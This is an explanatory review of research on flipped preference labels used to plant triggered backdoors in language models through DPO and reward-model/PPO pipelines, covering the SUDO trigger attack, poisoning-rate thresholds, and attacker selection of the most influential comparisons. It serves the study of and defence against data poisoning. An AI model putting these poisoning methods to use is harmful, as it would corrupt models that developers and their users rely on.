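# Flipped preference labels in direct preference optimization and in reward-model pipelines

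## How preference labels train a language model, with and without a reward model

Preference training comes late in building a language model, when the model already writes fluent text and follows instructions. Developers use it to push the model toward answers that people like better. The training data consists of comparisons, each with a prompt, two responses, and a label that marks one response as preferred. Developers use these comparisons in two main ways. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on them with a single loss. A reward-model pipeline first trains a separate reward model to score responses in line with the labels, then optimizes the language model to produce responses that score highly.

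DPO and reward-model pipelines both train on preference labels without checking whether they are correct. Steering DPO is usually said to take about a tenth as many flipped labels, in which the preferred and rejected responses are swapped, as steering a reward-model pipeline. *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) reported that corrupting 0.5% of comparisons is enough for DPO, against about 4 to 5% for the kind of pipeline attacked in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023). Whether that contrast holds depends on what the attackers changed in the data and on how each method uses labels to train the language model.

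### From labels to a reward model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) is the classic account of the reward-model route and describes OpenAI's InstructGPT models. OpenAI screened and hired about 40 contractors, showed them between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and asked them to rank the responses. Each ranking contained between six and 36 pairwise comparisons. The contractors were honest, as far as anyone knows, but they agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.

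Labels that noisy call for a model of probabilities, and most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each response y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), the reward. The chance that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

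The sigmoid function, σ, turns any number into a probability. Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, and DPO depends on this property.

A reward model is typically a copy of the language model with a new last layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts it to make the labels in the dataset as probable as possible, which means minimizing this quantity, averaged over all comparisons:

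reward-model loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

Here y⁺ is the response the label marks as preferred and y⁻ is the rejected one. The formula has no term for whether the label is right. The loss is close to zero when y⁺ scores far above y⁻, and it grows roughly linearly with the gap when y⁻ scores far above y⁺.

### From the reward model to the language model

In the second stage the developer treats the language model as a policy, a rule that gives each possible response a probability. Write π for the policy and π₀ for the reference model, the version from before preference training. The aim is to make the following as large as possible:

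average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The average is over prompts and over the responses that π generates to them. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving. A reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data. Without the penalty, the policy would drift away from such text or collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

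Developers cannot simply differentiate this objective, because language generation is discrete, so they use reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning algorithm in most experiments on flipped labels is proximal policy optimization (PPO), from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). In each round of PPO, the policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm raises the probability of responses that scored better than expected and lowers the probability of the rest.

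PPO adds a limit on each update. It uses the ratio of an output's probability under the new policy to its probability under the policy that generated the responses. Once an update moves that ratio outside a narrow band around 1, pushing it further in the same direction no longer improves the objective. This limit is separate from the KL penalty, which discourages the policy from drifting far from the reference model over the whole run.

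InstructGPT's PPO stage used 31,000 prompts and no human labels. The contractors influenced this stage only through the reward model and the example answers they had written for the earlier supervised stage.

### DPO: the same preference model without the separate scorer

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model and the reinforcement learning. They started from a known result: the KL-penalized objective has an exact solution. For any reward r, the best policy is

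π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

In words: take the probability of the response under the reference model, multiply it by a factor that grows with the reward, and divide by Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to one. Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless in practice. But the equation also works backwards, from policy to reward:

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

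The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The awkward term β log Z(x) is identical in both, so it cancels. Substituting what remains into the reward-model loss, with the policy under training in place of π*, gives

DPO loss = −log σ(β log[π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log[π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)])

This is the reward-model loss with r(x, y) replaced by the implicit reward, β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]. A response has a high implicit reward if it has become much more probable than it was under the reference model. To fit a label, training therefore has to raise the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's above its value under the reference model. The gradient puts most weight on comparisons that the implicit reward currently ranks against their labels.

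A small β lets the policy move a long way to fit its labels, including any false ones. Pathmanathan and colleagues used β = 0.1 in most of their runs. At that value, an implicit-reward lead of 1, enough for a 73% preference, requires the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one to grow by a factor of e¹⁰, about 22,000. Because a response's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words), a gain of about 10% per token over 100 tokens is enough. At β = 0.5, the same lead requires a factor of only 7.4.

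### One label followed through both routes

*A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) calls the reward-model route "indirect" and DPO "direct". In an invented example, a user asks whether ibuprofen is safe to take with a blood thinner. Response A warns of bleeding and suggests asking a pharmacist, while response B says there is no problem. An annotator prefers A, but somebody then flips the label, so the data records B as the preferred response.

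DPO computes the language model's loss directly from the flipped comparison. A gradient step on that loss changes the model's weights to favor the exact text of B over the exact text of A after that prompt. It also somewhat affects the model's answers to other prompts, since the same weights produce them.

In the reward-model route, the same flip raises the reward model's score for B relative to A but does not yet change the language model. During PPO, the policy writes its own answers to this question or others, and the reward model scores them. The flip affects the policy only to the extent that it changed how the reward model ranks these new answers. If the policy never writes anything like B, it does not receive the misplaced reward. Rando and Tramèr describe a malicious annotator who can mislabel the responses used to fit the reward model but can neither write nor label those the policy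 generates afterwards.

Training a separate reward model may protect the language model from flipped labels, but the structure of the pipeline alone does not prove that it does. The reward model scores every response in the PPO run, so any error it has learned from the labels affects training repeatedly. Under idealized assumptions, direct preference optimization and the reward-model pipeline also share the same optimum. Experiments are needed to settle the question, and they require a shared vocabulary.

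### Flips, triggers and poisoning rates

A label is flipped when the preferred and rejected responses in a comparison are swapped and their text is left unchanged. The poisoning rate is the share of all training comparisons that the attacker has corrupted. In the Anthropic dataset behind both quoted figures, with 42,537 comparisons about harmlessness, a rate of 0.5% is roughly 212 comparisons.

Interpreting percentages like these requires knowing the denominator. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, also poison supervised fine-tuning, an earlier training stage in which the model imitates example answers. They count corrupted examples in that stage as a share of its 4,500 refusals, so their 2% is 90 examples, or less than 0.4% of the stage's 24,500 examples.

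An untriggered attack flips labels without changing any prompts. The attacker aims to change the model's behavior in general, for instance to make it more willing to help with harmful requests. Zhou and colleagues formalize this as an adversary who inspects all n comparisons and then sets the labels of at most αn of them, where α is the poisoning rate.

In a triggered attack, or backdoor, which papers often classify as label flipping, the attacker adds a fixed string to the end of the prompt and then flips the label, hoping for a model that behaves well until the string appears. The attacker must be able to edit prompts as well as labels, and Pathmanathan and colleagues call such attacks less practical for that reason. Such access is plausible for the Anthropic data, because a single annotator both wrote the prompt and ranked the responses. Rando and Tramèr note that giving those two jobs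 to different people would make the pipeline more robust.

The edit also changes the learning problem. When a prompt has no trigger, honest labels on similar prompts work against a flipped label. No honest comparison contains the trigger string, so no honest label offsets what the model learns about it from the attacker. The reward-model route also depends on the developer reusing the reward-model training prompts in the PPO stage, which Rando and Tramèr state as an assumption. With fresh prompts, the trigger might never appear during PPO.

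Attackers can also either flip labels on random comparisons or select the comparisons that should have the largest effect. To select them, Pathmanathan and colleagues first trained a DPO model on the clean data and used it to rank the comparisons, which requires access to the dataset and a suitable model. Both quoted figures come from triggered attacks, but the 0.5% for DPO is for selected flips and the 5% for PPO is for random ones, so the figures differ in how the flips were chosen as well as in the training method.

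### Who could flip a label

Annotators are the most obvious potential attackers. If InstructGPT's 40 contractors had shared the work equally, each would have controlled 2.5% of the labels, which is above the figure quoted for DPO and below the one for PPO. However, a single contractor could choose only among the comparisons they were assigned, and would have trouble matching an attacker who ranks the whole dataset to choose which labels to flip.

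Bad labels can also enter through user feedback. Rando and Tramèr warn about developers who automatically use ratings from chat interfaces open to millions of untrusted people. A third source is public datasets, which Rafailov and colleagues expected developers to reuse to save the cost of collecting labels. Sanderson and colleagues point out that data from third parties can't always be fully verified. Microsoft's security researchers treat this as a current supply-chain problem. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) discuss how poisoned datasets and model checkpoints can trigger the remote execution of malicious code.

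Some developers collect labels in ways that would reduce the effect of a single bad annotator. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that the company Reflection had five people label each pair and averaged the three labels that agreed most, which would usually exclude a single dissenting label.

### Who still uses each route

DPO remains common among developers who publish their full recipes. *Olmo 3* (2025) puts preference tuning between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for both its reasoning model and its chat model. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) identifies that stage as DPO and finds the same order in Tülu 3, another open recipe. It also breaks the Olmo 3 preference data into 125,000 pairs from a heuristic, 125,000 judged by a GPT model, and 10,000 multi-turn pairs. To corrupt most of those labels,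 an attacker would have to tamper with the heuristic, the judge or the finished file, because no human annotators produced them. Developers also use DPO on small models. *Limite 1B* (2026) reports one pass of a variant that averages the implicit reward over the length of the response.

The reward-model route is still in use at companies that already run large-scale reinforcement learning, though usually without PPO. Reflection, whose Beam model has 501 billion parameters, calibrates a generative reward model against fresh human judgments. The reward model is a language model that compares the policy's answer with a fixed alternative and returns one of five verdicts. Amazon's *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-stage recipe that ends with reinforcement learning from human feedback. The team put this stage last because its reward is the easiest to game. They commissioned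 no new human labels.

Beam's training uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO). *WildTrace* (2026) explains that GRPO samples several responses to each prompt and rates each one against the rest of its group, so it doesn't need the extra model that PPO uses to estimate expected reward. A corrupted reward model could also distort GRPO training, but the quoted 4 to 5% was measured using PPO and the older kind of reward model, which outputs a single number.

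According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning after pretraining, teams working on reasoning and agents often skip preference tuning and instead train on rewards that a program can check, such as whether an answer is correct.

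## A reward model corrupted by 0.5% of labels and a policy that needed 5%

The figure of about 5% for reward-model pipelines comes from experiments that Rando and Tramèr ran in 2023 on Meta's open-weight Llama 2 models. They measured the effect of corrupted comparisons after training the reward model and again after using PPO to train a language model against it. With about 212 corrupted comparisons, the reward model scored the more harmful response higher more than half the time when the trigger was present. Changing the language model's behavior took more than 2,000. Llama 2 is now old and PPO is less common, so the gap between the two measurements matters more today than the exact percentages.

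### Setting up the attack

Collecting new human feedback would have cost too much, so Rando and Tramèr simulated a malicious annotator by editing the "harmless-base" part of Anthropic's public dataset. Annotators had marked the less harmful of two responses in each comparison. Rando and Tramèr took a random share of the comparisons, added SUDO (the name of a Unix command that runs other commands with an administrator's rights) to the end of each prompt, and swapped the labels. The attack was meant to produce a model that behaved safely on ordinary prompts but complied with any harmful request ending in SUDO. Earlier attacks on instruction tuning had needed only around 100 examples, but they were designed for narrower purposes, such as making a model negative about one named entity.

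Many of these swaps carry little information about harm. Sanderson and colleagues, who used the same data, give an example in which a user asks how to ambush a politician. In one response the assistant claims to have no idea, and in the other it says this is a very serious question. Neither response helps the user, so flipping the label hardly rewards compliance.

Rando and Tramèr first fine-tuned models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters to imitate the preferred responses in both the harmlessness data and a companion set about helpfulness. Starting from these models, they trained reward models on the harmlessness comparisons alone. They then ran PPO for one pass through the prompts (one epoch), using a 7-billion-parameter reward model to score the answers of both sizes of language model. They reused the prompts from reward-model training, including the triggers, so at a poisoning rate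 of 5%, one PPO prompt in 20 ended in SUDO.

### How far the reward model turned

Rando and Tramèr tested the reward models on about 2,200 held-out comparisons, once in their original form and once with the trigger SUDO added to every prompt. Accuracy is the percentage of comparisons in which the reward model gives the higher score to the response that people preferred. A successful attack lowers accuracy when the trigger is present and does not change it otherwise.

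| Poisoning rate | 7B, no trigger | 7B, trigger | 13B, no trigger | 13B, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1 | 73.3 | 76.6 | 76.3 |
| 0.5% | 74.5 | 42.5 | 75.0 | 45.1 |
| 1% | 74.6 | 42.3 | 75.8 | 42.0 |
| 3% | 74.1 | 38.2 | 76.4 | 29.5 |
| 4% | 74.0 | 30.4 | 76.0 | 31.4 |
| 5% | 74.4 | 28.2 | 77.0 | 28.7 |
| 10% | 74.1 | 27.2 | 75.2 | 28.4 |

In one place the paper mistakenly gives the lowest rate as "0.05% (N=212)", but 212 of 42,537 comparisons is 0.5%.

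The reward model's accuracy without the trigger barely changed even when 10% of the data was corrupt, so a developer who tested it on ordinary held-out comparisons would notice nothing wrong. The larger model was not consistently safer than the smaller one. Six other trigger strings, including a single dollar sign, produced similar trends.

At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, the 7B reward model's accuracy with the trigger present dropped to 42.5%. A reward model that guessed at random would score 50%, and one that reversed all its usual judgments when the trigger appeared would score about 27%, because it normally gets 73% right. The model had therefore gone about two thirds of the way from normal behavior to complete reversal, and it still favored the harmless response in more than four cases out of ten. At 5% the reversal was almost complete. Both reward models were corrupted, but PPO would get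 a much less consistent signal from the one poisoned at 0.5%.

Accuracy also leaves out the size of the difference between two scores, which affects PPO training. Rando and Tramèr compared these differences with and without the trigger and found that, with more poisoning, the reward model scored harmful responses higher by a larger margin when the trigger was present. The pairs with the largest differences without the trigger had the largest reversed differences with it.

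### What reached the language model

For the second measurement, Rando and Tramèr drew 224 prompts at random from the test set and generated an answer to each with and without the trigger. They then removed the trigger from the prompts, so that it could not influence the scores, and scored the answers with a 7B reward model trained on clean data. They judged an attack successful when answers generated with the trigger scored clearly lower than those generated without it, but they set no numerical cutoff.

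With clean data, PPO made the answers much less harmful than supervised training alone, and adding SUDO to a prompt had no effect. With corrupted data, the backdoor first appeared at a poisoning rate of 5% in both the 7B and 13B models and was stronger at 10%. The average score on prompts without the trigger stayed about the same.

The paper's sample answers clarify what "appeared" means. One prompt asks whether it would be best to run over a person who is standing in front of the car and won't move. With the trigger added, the models trained at 4% still deflected the question or asked the user not to do it. At 5%, the 13B model said yes, while the 7B model described the scene at length and ended by asking what the driver should do. At 10%, both recommended running the person over. The effect therefore began at 5%, but the models were not yet reliably harmful at that level.

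Without the trigger, the models trained at 10% answered most of the sampled prompts with only an ellipsis. These replies are harmless, so they do not lower the average harmlessness score, but users would soon notice them. The claim that the attack leaves ordinary behavior intact is therefore well supported for safety but much less so for usefulness.

At a 4% poisoning rate, the 7B reward model was right on only 30.4% of triggered comparisons, nearly as low as the 28.2% at 5%. Yet the language models trained at 4% stayed safe and those trained at 5% did not, so something other than the reward model's accuracy must have decided the outcome. Rando and Tramèr point to two quantities that grow with the poisoning rate: the reward model's confidence, and the number of PPO prompts on which a harmful answer earns a high reward. The second matters because each triggered prompt gives the policy another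 chance to write a harmful answer that PPO can reinforce. Neither quantity should jump between 4% and 5%, though, and only one run is reported for each setting, so the exact threshold may be partly due to chance.

Later authors have quoted this threshold loosely. Pathmanathan and colleagues variously give it as "at least 4%", "3-4%" and "4-5%". In their own summary, Rando and Tramèr report that the general attack succeeds only from 5%, while attacks on a single topic succeed from about 3%.

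### Variations at 3%

Rando and Tramèr also looked for conditions under which the attack would work with fewer corrupted comparisons. They ran several versions of the pipeline with the 7B model at a 3% poisoning rate (about 1,280 comparisons), at which the standard attack had failed.

One version of the experiment trained the model to be helpful as well as harmless, because a policy trained only for harmlessness might learn to decline everything and so never learn the backdoor. Adding the helpfulness data made no difference.

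Running PPO for two epochs produced a backdoor with 3% of labels corrupted, although it was weaker than the one produced by a single epoch at 5%. Only the amount of PPO training had changed, which is good evidence that the policy stage was the obstacle. It also means that 5% cannot be a fixed threshold for reward-model pipelines, and a developer who trains for longer may be vulnerable at a lower rate of label corruption.

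Rando and Tramèr also conclude that the poisoning rate matters more than the absolute number of poisoned prompts seen in training. Two epochs at 3% exposed the policy to triggered prompts about 2,550 times, compared with about 2,130 times in one epoch at 5%, but produced a weaker backdoor. However, with random corruption, the 7B reward model was right on 38.2% of triggered comparisons at 3% and 28.2% at 5%. Its preferences were therefore less thoroughly reversed at 3%, which could explain the weaker backdoor even if the rate of poisoned prompts had no effect.

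The experiments also cannot separate the effect of the corruption rate from that of the number of distinct corrupted comparisons, because the dataset was always the same size. The difference matters for larger datasets. With ten times as many comparisons, an attacker would need ten times as many corrupted ones if the rate determines success, but still only about 2,100, or 0.5%, if the number does. Evidence from another kind of training favors the number. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that as few as 250 malicious documents could plant a backdoor in models of 600 million and 13 billion parameters, even though the larger model had trained on over 20 times as much data. Because that study poisoned documents rather than preference labels, its result is a reason to test the question in preference training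 but doesn't settle it.

A third version corrupted only conversations about murder. With 3% of labels corrupted, the attack had high success on prompts about murder and limited effect on other kinds of harm. An attacker targeting one subject can therefore succeed with fewer corrupted labels than one who wants a trigger that works on any subject.

### Choosing which comparisons to corrupt

So far the corrupted comparisons had mostly been random. Rando and Tramèr also simulated what they call an oracle attacker, who knows which comparisons are the most harmful. They trained a reward model on clean data, used it to score both responses in every comparison, and corrupted the comparisons with the largest score gaps. Because many pairs in this dataset contain two equally unhelpful responses, one would expect this to do more harm than random corruption.

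They report that the oracle attack was "very close to random poisoning" and that attacks limited to one topic were also comparable. Their detailed results for the 7B reward model are less consistent. The figures below are accuracies with the trigger present, so a lower number means a more successful attack.

| Poisoning rate | Random comparisons | Most harmful comparisons | One topic |
|---|---|---|---|
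| 0.5% | 42.5 | 49.1 | 54.4 |
| 1% | 42.3 | 43.7 | 36.3 |
| 3% | 38.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |
| 4% | 30.4 | 29.1 | 28.2 |
| 5% | 28.2 | 28.1 | 29.2 |
| 10% | 27.2 | 26.9 | not reported |

At 0.5%, choosing the most harmful comparisons weakened the attack by 6.6 points. At 3%, it strengthened the attack by 9.2 points and brought the reward model about as close to complete reversal as random corruption did at 4 or 5%. With a test set of 2,200 comparisons, the sampling error in each figure is only about one point, too small to explain either difference. Variation between training runs might explain some of the difference, since each figure describes one trained model. By 5%, the three methods are level because there is almost nothing left to reverse.

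Rando and Tramèr do not discuss the change of sign. Plausibly, variety matters most when there are few examples. The 212 most extreme comparisons, or 212 about murder, may train the reward model to reverse its ranking only on similar cases, while 212 random ones cover more of the test set. With 1,280 comparisons there may be enough variety either way, which would give the stronger examples an advantage. Nobody can check this from the table alone, but it fits the poor performance of the single-topic attack at 0.5%.

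These numbers matter for the comparison with DPO because the 0.5% figure for DPO depends on selected flips. Pathmanathan and colleagues cite Rando and Tramèr for the claim that selecting comparisons by reward gap does not make an attack on PPO more efficient, but the evidence is much weaker than the citation suggests. Rando and Tramèr's written finding is about the reward model, and the table contradicts it at 3%. For the language model, they ran the full pipeline with an oracle attacker at 3% and plotted the scores, but in the text they don't report a number or say whether the attack succeeded. The reward model's accuracy in that run, 29.0%, doesn't help predict the outcome, because it lies between the accuracies for the random attack that failed at 4% and the one that succeeded at 5%.

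### Corrupted examples in the supervised stage

The 5% figure comes from models that Rando and Tramèr had fine-tuned on the preferred responses in the corrupted dataset before any preference training. The starting model had therefore already been trained to give the more harmful response to prompts ending in SUDO. They say in a footnote that they did this for simplicity and that the attack also works when the supervised data is clean, but they give no figures to support this.

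Rando and Tramèr also tested supervised training without PPO. Models fine-tuned on data corrupted at 5% and 10% did not develop a backdoor that worked on unfamiliar prompts and topics, and Rando and Tramèr conclude that PPO is responsible for spreading the behavior. The supervised stage was therefore not sufficient to cause it, though it may still have been necessary.

Sanderson and colleagues later corrupted the two stages separately, using newer models (Llama 3 and Qwen3) and random triggered flips in the same harmlessness data. When they corrupted only the supervised examples, PPO with a clean reward model reduced the attack's success rate to near zero. When they corrupted only the reward model's comparisons, almost no triggered prompts produced harmful answers, even at a corruption rate of 5%. Corrupting both stages worked on the larger models, and they conclude that clean PPO had deactivated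 the supervised backdoor without eliminating it. If the same holds for Llama 2, the 5% figure applies to an attack on both stages, and an attacker who can change only preference data would need to corrupt more.

That would contradict the footnote, and the newer evidence also has a weakness. According to the caption, the results for the reward model alone come from Qwen3 1.7B, the smallest model in the study, on which Sanderson and colleagues say even the combined attack failed. In a related test on a larger model, Llama 3 8B, they put one trigger in the supervised data and a different one in 3% of the reward model's comparisons. The second trigger hardly changed the answers' scores. This agrees with the failure of the standard attack at 3% in the older experiments, but it doesn't show what would happen at 5%.

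### Why PPO might have held back the corruption

Rando and Tramèr offer two explanations. The first is that the pipeline gives the attacker no direct control over the policy's answers during PPO. The second is that preference training already tolerates a lot of noise, since annotators often disagree, and that this tolerance extends to malicious labels.

The structural explanation fits the results better. Tolerance of noisy labels should appear in the reward model, where the labels are used, but the reward model learned to respond to the trigger from 212 comparisons. Whatever protected the policy therefore acted during PPO. These experiments do not isolate the cause, which later work addresses more directly.

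Some features of the setup could have made the attack look harder than it would be in practice. The responses in the dataset came from Anthropic's models, not from the Llama models being trained, so the reward model learned about harmful answers that the policy might never write. Rando and Tramèr also could not design prompts to suit the model under attack. They caution that a pipeline where people rate the current model's own answers might behave differently. Other assumptions favored the attacker, since nobody checked the labels for quality and the PPO stage reused every triggered prompt.

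The PPO runs were also fragile. Rando and Tramèr describe reinforcement learning from human feedback as "a brittle process" that can easily end in malformed or useless text. To keep it stable, they added examples of such text to the reward model's data as rejected responses and tuned the KL penalty and the number of training iterations. Even so, one of their 7B models answered a triggered prompt by repeating the same few words until it ran out of space. They argue that this does not affect their main result because the models did maximize the reward, and the large improvement from PPO on clean data supports this argument. But in that training every prompt rewarded harmless answers, whereas a model has to learn a backdoor from the few prompts that carry the trigger, under a KL penalty chosen to keep the text readable. Their experiments do not show how the 5% threshold would change with a weaker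 penalty.

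## DPO steered by about 212 flipped comparisons

The 0.5% figure for DPO comes from experiments by Pathmanathan and colleagues at the University of Maryland, who posted a preprint in June 2024 and published a shorter version at the AAAI conference in April 2025. About 212 flipped comparisons changed how their models behaved, provided the attacker chose them carefully and the developer trained for several epochs. This is good evidence that choosing which comparisons to flip makes an attack more effective, but much weaker evidence that DPO is easier to steer than PPO, which is the conclusion other authors usually draw from it.

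### Training and scoring

Pathmanathan and colleagues attacked Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma, three open-weight models with about 7 billion parameters each. They trained the models with DPO on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, with β at 0.1, and measured the result after two, three, four and five epochs. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them.

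The corrupted comparisons carried a trigger, as in the PPO experiments. In some runs the group chose them at random, and in others it chose them using scores from a DPO model trained on clean data.

They then scored answers to 200 test prompts in two ways. GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 5 against a list of prohibited uses. A 1 means the model declined or changed the subject, a 3 means it went along with the request without precautions but wrote nothing glaringly inappropriate, and a 5 means it did everything the user asked. The second measure is the gap between the scores that a reward model trained on clean data gives to answers written without the trigger and with it. A larger gap means a stronger backdoor, but the units are arbitrary, so the gap is useful only for comparing runs.

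### Random and selected flips on Llama 2

| Poisoning rate | Flips | GPT-4 score, 2 epochs | GPT-4 score, 5 epochs | Reward gap, 2 epochs | Reward gap, 5 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | random | 1.99 | 2.30 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| 0.1% | selected | 1.79 | 2.28 | −0.08 | 0.54 |
| 0.5% | random | 1.99 | 2.26 | −0.20 | 0.08 |
| 0.5% | selected | 2.09 | 3.42 | 0.78 | 2.46 |
| 1% | random | 1.98 | 2.20 | −0.04 | 0.36 |
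| 1% | selected | 2.50 | 3.46 | 1.32 | 2.95 |
| 4% | random | 2.45 | 3.43 | 0.41 | 3.02 |
| 4% | selected | 4.18 | 4.24 | 5.42 | 5.55 |
| 5% | random | 2.93 | 2.93 | 2.12 | 4.26 |
| 5% | selected | 3.98 | 4.32 | 4.93 | 5.80 |

The results don't include a model trained on clean data, but the runs with few random flips are a reasonable substitute. With random flips at 1% or less, GPT-4's average score ranged from 1.72 to 2.30 over all the epochs tested, and the reward gap stayed below 0.6. After two epochs, the model trained with 212 selected flips (0.5% of the comparisons) scored 2.09, which is inside that range. It exceeded the range only with more training, scoring 2.61 after three epochs, 2.96 after four and 3.42 after five.

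The claim that selected flips at 0.5% are as effective as random flips at 4 to 5% is based on the five-epoch result. GPT-4's scores are almost identical, at 3.42 for selected flips at 0.5% and 3.43 for random flips at 4%. The reward gaps differ more, at 2.46 for selected flips at 0.5%, 3.02 for random flips at 4% and 4.26 for random flips at 5%. An attacker needs selected flips at 1%, with a gap of 2.95, to roughly match the reward gap from random flips at 4%. Selection therefore cuts the number of flips needed by a factor of eight when measured by GPT-4's scores and about four when measured by reward gap.

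The near-perfect match in GPT-4's scores is probably luck. With 5% of labels flipped at random, GPT-4's average score was 2.93 after both two and five epochs, although the reward gap doubled over the same period. After five epochs, GPT-4 also rated the model trained at 5% as less harmful than the one trained at 4%, while the reward model ranked them the other way round. Pathmanathan and colleagues describe the two measures as consistent. They do agree on the broad trend, but not on differences of half a point, and the paper gives no error bars for these figures.

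A score of 3.42 is also well short of full compliance. The average doesn't show whether the model gave mildly bad answers to most prompts or complied fully with some and refused others. With selected flips at 4%, the score was already 4.18 after two epochs. For Llama 2, the backdoor therefore becomes visible at a flip rate of roughly 0.5%, but a strong backdoor requires a higher rate.

### Mistral and Gemma

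For the other two models, Pathmanathan and colleagues tabulate only the reward gap. Each cell below gives the gap after two epochs, then after five.

| Poisoning rate | Mistral, random | Mistral, selected | Gemma, random | Gemma, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.35 / 0.14 | 0.29 / 1.62 | 0.23 / −0.12 | 2.65 / 2.49 |
| 1% | 0.08 / 0.58 | 3.59 / 4.57 | −0.40 / 1.80 | 5.33 / 5.00 |
| 4% | 1.63 / 3.01 | 5.69 / 6.22 | 4.72 / 5.25 | 6.01 / 5.98 |
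| 5% | 1.57 / 3.57 | 6.65 / 6.85 | 5.90 / 6.27 | 6.11 / 7.23 |

At the lowest rate, Mistral took longer than Llama 2 to show an effect. Selected flips at 0.5% had no visible effect after two epochs, and after five they produced about half the gap that random flips produced at 4%. Doubling the rate of selected flips to 1% sharply increased the gap to 4.57, more than random flips produced at 5%.

Gemma was easier to steer with both selected and random flips. Selected flips at 0.5% worked after only two epochs, and further training didn't strengthen the backdoor. Random flips at 4% produced a gap of 4.72 after two epochs, and selected flips at 0.5% again reached only about half of that.

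The claim that selected flips at 0.5% equal random flips at 4% therefore rests on GPT-4's ratings of Llama 2. On all three models, selected flips at 1% had about as much effect after five epochs as random flips at 4%, or more. At 0.5%, selected flips had a clear effect on every model, while random flips had no clear effect on any.

Pathmanathan and colleagues also found that a lower β made DPO easier to steer, in tests on Llama 2 with 4 to 5% corruption. They didn't repeat these tests at 0.5%, so it is unclear whether 212 selected flips would still work with a higher β.

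### What the attacker had to know

To choose which comparisons to flip, an attacker needs the labeled data, knowledge of the model and enough computing power to train it once. Someone who publishes a preference dataset, or tampers with a finished one, could have all three, especially now that many developers start from open-weight models.

The right comparisons to flip also depend on the model. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that the comparisons ranked most influential for Llama 2 had almost no overlap with those for the other models. Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of their top 0.5%, or about 47 of 212 comparisons, where chance would give about one, but most of the selection was still specific to one model.

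They suggest that an attacker could use an open model to choose flips for a closed one. The overlap makes this plausible for some pairs of models, but it is only indirect evidence. A direct test would be to choose flips with Gemma, train Mistral on them and see whether the backdoor appears. If the 47 shared comparisons caused most of the effect, the attack might transfer well. If the effect depends on having all 212, the attack would probably fail, since Mistral barely responded to flipping 0.5% of the comparisons even when the flips were chosen for it.

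More elaborate ways of selecting comparisons didn't improve on the simple score. Choosing them by the direction of their gradients, meaning the weight changes each comparison would cause, beat random choice but did worse than the score. Combining gradient direction with the score was worse than using the score alone at low rates. On Mistral at 0.5%, the combination reduced the five-epoch gap from 1.62 to 0.55.

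Pathmanathan and colleagues also tried spreading the selected flips over different kinds of prompt, in case an attacker with few flips was using them on near-duplicates. Variety could explain why random flips worked better than the most harmful ones at 0.5% in Rando and Tramèr's reward model. For DPO, spreading the flips made almost no difference. On Mistral at 0.5%, the gap after five epochs was 1.62 without grouping, 1.87 with the flips spread over three groups of prompts, and 1.73 with ten groups. Either DPO generalizes from a narrow set of flips more easily than that reward model did, or the highest-scoring comparisons were already varied enough.

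### Without a trigger

All the results so far depend on a trigger. Pathmanathan and colleagues also flipped labels on Mistral without changing the prompts, as a dishonest annotator who can't edit prompts would have to do. They needed to flip 25% of the labels selectively to match the effect of flipping 50% at random. That is about 10,600 comparisons, fifty times the roughly 212 that worked with a trigger, and the group calls an attack on that scale impractical. Even random flips with a trigger worked significantly better than selected flips without one.

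Random flips at 50% are an odd standard to match, because they leave each label as likely to favor the harmful response as the harmless one. On average, the data then teaches no preference for either, and the resulting model is probably close to one that never had harmlessness training. If so, an attacker who can select which labels to flip needs to flip a quarter of them to cancel the training, and might need to flip more to reverse it. Selection reduced the number of flips needed by a factor of two here, compared with a factor of four to eight with a trigger.

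Another kind of attack also needed far fewer poisoned examples when it used a trigger. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) describes how ordinary reinforcement learning can strengthen a behavior that an attacker planted earlier. On Alibaba's open model Qwen3 8B, an attack with a trigger needed 40 to 45 poisoned examples, while one without a trigger needed about 3,000. The proposed reason is that an attack without a trigger has to overcome the model's normal behavior on every input. The poisoned examples weren't flipped preference labels, so these counts don't apply to label flipping, but the ratio of about 70 is close to the factor of 50 for DPO.

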